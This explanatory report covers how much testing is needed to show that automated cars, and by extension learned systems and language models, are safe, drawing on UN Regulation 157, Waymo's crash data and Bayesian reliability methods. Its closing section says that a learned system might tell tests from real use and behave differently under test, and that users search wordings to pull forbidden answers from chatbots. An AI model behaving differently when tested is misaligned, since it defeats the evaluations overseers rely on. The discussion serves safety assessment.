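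The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance at each level of injury, with an extra safety factor. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, so the system must cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system's count excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human figures exclude them too.

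The engineers then list hazard scenarios and give each a share of the permitted risk. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead is so rare that they accept the risk without a countermeasure. But the car meets a stationary vehicle partly blocking its lane every 50 hours, and if it did not react, one collision in ten would be fatal. To keep this scenario below one death in a billion hours, the car may fail in only one of every two million encounters. Proving this directly would take about two million successful trials.

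Redundancy reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose a car has a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and brakes if at least two of the three detect an obstacle. In 1,000 trials, the sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. To allow for the limited data, engineers estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this figure by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 trials, a hundred times as many.

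The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If something blinded two sensors at once in one in 10,000 encounters, this alone would make the system fail nine times as often as calculated, yet there would be a 90% chance of not seeing it in 1,000 trials. Werling and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. They use different kinds of sensor, train the software for each on separate data, and model the common causes they have identified. They also concede that the dependence between failures is hard to estimate when failures are rare. Common causes that nobody has identified belong to Area 3.

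The engineers combine traffic, sensor errors, braking and injuries in one network of probabilities. They use data from customers' cars to estimate how often situations occur, and staged trials on a test track to measure how the new sensors perform in the rare ones. A computer then draws random cases from the network. In the example, 100,000 cases gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour for the blocked lane alone, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The analysis identified speed as the main cause, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

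This method makes much better use of data than counting crashes, and it shows engineers what to improve. But it calculates the risk from a model, and the margin of error in the example does not cover errors in that model or scenarios missing from it. Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can claim to list every hazard. They rely on monitoring after release, in which a team working around the clock examines every emergency stop in the fleet and can have the system switched off on particular stretches of road. They report that the cars are operating within expectations but give no figures for distance or accidents.

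BMW's approval does not refute the Darmstadt review, because BMW still needed road data and track tests and chose a narrow operational design domain. A simulation by exida, where one of the paper's authors works, suggests how much limiting the domain matters. When another car cut in, a redundant system met its risk target only under favourable conditions and clearly missed it across the full range of traffic. Exida had to use estimates based on experience because carmakers had not released their fleet data for publication.

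### What UN Regulation 157 demands

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping systems, which took effect in January 2021, is the legal route to approval for such a system. The regulation requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users, and to cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It does not require a statistically sufficient test distance.

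The regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for which collisions are preventable. In its original model for a car cutting in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres before the brakes act. If the model driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. This sets a clear standard for each scenario but does not give an accident rate, because a system could outperform the model driver in every cut-in and still brake dangerously for a shadow.

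The regulation relies largely on oversight of the manufacturer to address hazards that the tests do not cover. Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety analysis and development processes, test the car on a track and observe it in real traffic. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the fleet and report critical incidents to the authority. Assessors can establish through an audit whether a company has searched carefully for unknown hazards, but not how many remain.

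The regulation at first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes. This resembles the stepwise introduction that Wachenfeld and Winner proposed, but the regulators may not have drawn on their chapter, since slow traffic is an obvious place to start. The steps differ from Wachenfeld's later proposal, in which the permitted distance grows as evidence from the fleet accumulates. By June 2022, too few cars with such systems had reached customers for their accident record to justify the higher speed.

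The European Union has gone further towards a numerical target. Its Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion, but lets manufacturers justify a different measure. Exida welcomes a quantitative target because engineers in other industries have used numbers to find the weakest parts of a system. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that it met the EU figure, using only driving data, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a fatality, which would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving day and night.

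## What the argument implies for learned systems

Wachenfeld and Winner's calculation uses the number of failures a car has, whatever their cause. It therefore applies equally to a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. To rule out rare failures by counting, testers need a very large number of independent trials that resemble real use.

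### How many uses rule out a rare failure

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one of every 100 million uses. If it failed exactly that often, the chance of n uses without a failure would be

(1 − 1/100,000,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/100,000,000)

This chance falls to 5% when n reaches about 300 million. A use can be a trip, a traffic situation or a question to a chatbot. Running the same thousand cases 300,000 times does not count as 300 million trials, because the repeats are not independent.

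The general result predates the debate about automated cars. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London published *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which considers an assessor who begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run without failing. The program has only about an even chance of running equally long again. To have even odds of running another billion hours without failing, it would first have to run that long, about 114,000 years, without a failure. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues cite the 1993 work in their 2025 paper to support the point that testing alone cannot demonstrate such reliability in automated vehicles.

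### What earlier evidence can save

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account, but normally requires a prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, one of the methods Zhao and colleagues review, needs only a partial statement, such as an assessor being 90% sure that the system fails at most once in a billion uses. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

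For the target of one failure in 100 million uses, the worst case is a 90% chance that the system fails exactly once in a billion uses and a 10% chance that it only just misses the target. After n uses without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

0.9 · e^(−n/10⁹) / [0.9 · e^(−n/10⁹) + 0.1 · e^(−n/10⁸)]

This reaches 95% after about 83 million uses instead of 300 million. But the reduction depends almost entirely on how sure the assessor is at the start. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 327 million uses, and one who starts out 95% sure needs no test. The method stops assessors from assuming more than they have stated, but it does not establish whether the statement is true. They have to justify it from design reviews, component tests or the record of an earlier system, and Zhao and colleagues regard how to choose suitable priors for automated vehicles as an open problem.

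### What learning changes

Zhao and colleagues point out that scenario-based testing needs fewer tests because it assumes that failures cluster in certain parts of the scenario space. Image recognition software may not fit that assumption. It might detect a pedestrian at 30 metres and miss the same pedestrian at 28 because the light has changed. If failures are scattered like this, each pass is a single trial that reveals little about neighbouring cases. A thousand passes on randomly chosen cases within one scenario then show only that the system fails in fewer than about three in a thousand such cases.

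Retraining adds a further difficulty because it can alter many parts of a neural network at once and change its behaviour in unintended ways, whereas an engineer who rewrites a braking rule can often list the situations it affects. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a December 2025 recall by Waymo after its robotaxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed software update could be responsible. Waymo did not directly address this, but said that it rigorously tests every major update.

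Past improvement is weak evidence that the next version will be safe. Statistical models can extrapolate how software becomes more reliable as developers repair it, but Zhao and colleagues warn that nobody can trust these models in advance, especially for software that already fails very rarely.

The conditions of use also change. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Earlier driving could have included single broken traffic lights without showing what happens when lights fail across a city. The incident also illustrates why independence matters, since one cause stopped many cars at once.

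In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles that supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component, check that the training and test data suit those requirements, and give evidence that the component meets them. Developers also have to plan for monitoring and changes after release. The specification does not set a general test distance, so developers still have to justify how much of the evidence from before retraining applies to the retrained system.

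### Waymo's record

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. The approximate counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
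|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Injury rates can be estimated reliably long before fatality rates because injuries are much more common. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers on these streets are involved in an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so a fleet could show with 95% confidence that it does better by driving about 800,000 miles without one. The Argument's early 2026 article *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts the interval for fatal crashes at 56 million miles, so the equivalent test would take 168 million miles.

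Waymo raises the human injury rate in its comparison because, by a national estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the overall finding. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study still depends on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

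The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are in the car to get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. So empty seats probably don't explain most of the difference.

Waymo's distance is about 437 million km, a fifth of the 2.1 billion km in Wachenfeld and Winner's example for all German roads. The comparison is only illustrative, because the German figure includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets and leaves out freeways. Even among Waymo's cities, human drivers' injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer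 rear-end injury crashes, so roads with a different mix of crashes could give a different overall result.

The German calculation also requires the same system throughout the test, whereas Waymo combines all its software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. The combined rate is an average, and it describes the next release only if that release is no worse. If a faulty new release drove the last 5 million miles and had injury crashes as often as human drivers, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles. That is still 81% below the human benchmark.

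Someone who analyzed that release separately would find about 19 injury crashes, compared with the three expected at the old rate. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million miles by the end of March, and its fleet drove roughly 50 million more by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet drives 5 million miles in about nine days. A developer can therefore detect a bad release quickly from injury counts, but only after the release has hurt people.

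### The dispute over fatal crashes

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, neither of which they directly caused. Zipper divided the distance by the number of deaths and concluded that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. The Argument objected that this method counts every death in a multi-vehicle crash against Waymo, while the national figure counts each death once across all the vehicles involved. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, divides each death among the vehicles involved. By that method Waymo's share is 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles, which makes it look more than three times as safe as human drivers.

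Even with correct arithmetic, two fatal crashes are too few to settle the matter. If human drivers are involved in a fatal crash every 56 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about a ninth of the human rate to three times it. Koopman, Waymo and The Argument agree that fatal crashes alone cannot yet show whether the cars are safer.

A report published in New York in July 2026 had the same problem. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* said that robotaxis might cause more serious crashes than the city's professional drivers. According to Gothamist, the report put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, found that a single crash accounted for a third of Waymo's rate. A speeding driver had hit a line of cars at a red light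 in San Francisco, pushing one into an empty, stationary Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1. Gothamist adds that the report's own researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data.

Koopman calculates in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would take about 300 million miles without a fatality to show that fatal crashes happen no more than once in 100 million miles. When Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week, driving that far would have taken about 20 years. At its spring 2026 pace it would take about 18 months, but a fatal crash would lengthen the test. The calculation also assumes that no update introduces a new fault. Koopman does not accept that assumption, and told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. A company that makes major updates more often than every 18 months would then never finish the test.

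The remaining disagreement is about how well injuries predict deaths. The Argument considers large reductions in injuries and airbag deployments sufficient grounds for allowing Waymo's cars. Waymo's reduction is largest for the most serious crashes, so on the streets where it drives, automation is unlikely to be preventing minor accidents while adding severe ones, as Wachenfeld warned it might. Most of these streets have speed limits of 35 mph or less, as Henry Liu of the University of Michigan points out, so the injury data do not show what would happen on faster roads. Liu also suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often.

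Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests don't cover new kinds of accident that only a machine would cause. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had thrown the person under it. Replaying typical human crashes would probably not have revealed that fault.

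### When tests stop resembling use

Developers of language models also have to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer. They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions to a much larger number, and their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Like the extrapolation from near-misses to collisions, this method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the observed cases and that later questions resemble the tested ones.

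That assumption fails if a system behaves differently under test. Volkswagen built diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. A learned system might come to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. If it then behaved differently in tests, 300 million successful trials would measure only its behaviour under test, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Testers would need trials that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

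Users who look for failures also break the assumption. Few people on the road try to make a robotaxi crash, but some chatbot users try one wording after another until they get a forbidden answer. A wording that appears once in 100 million ordinary questions can become common once someone finds and shares it. The failure rate then depends on how hard people search, which a sample of ordinary questions cannot measure.
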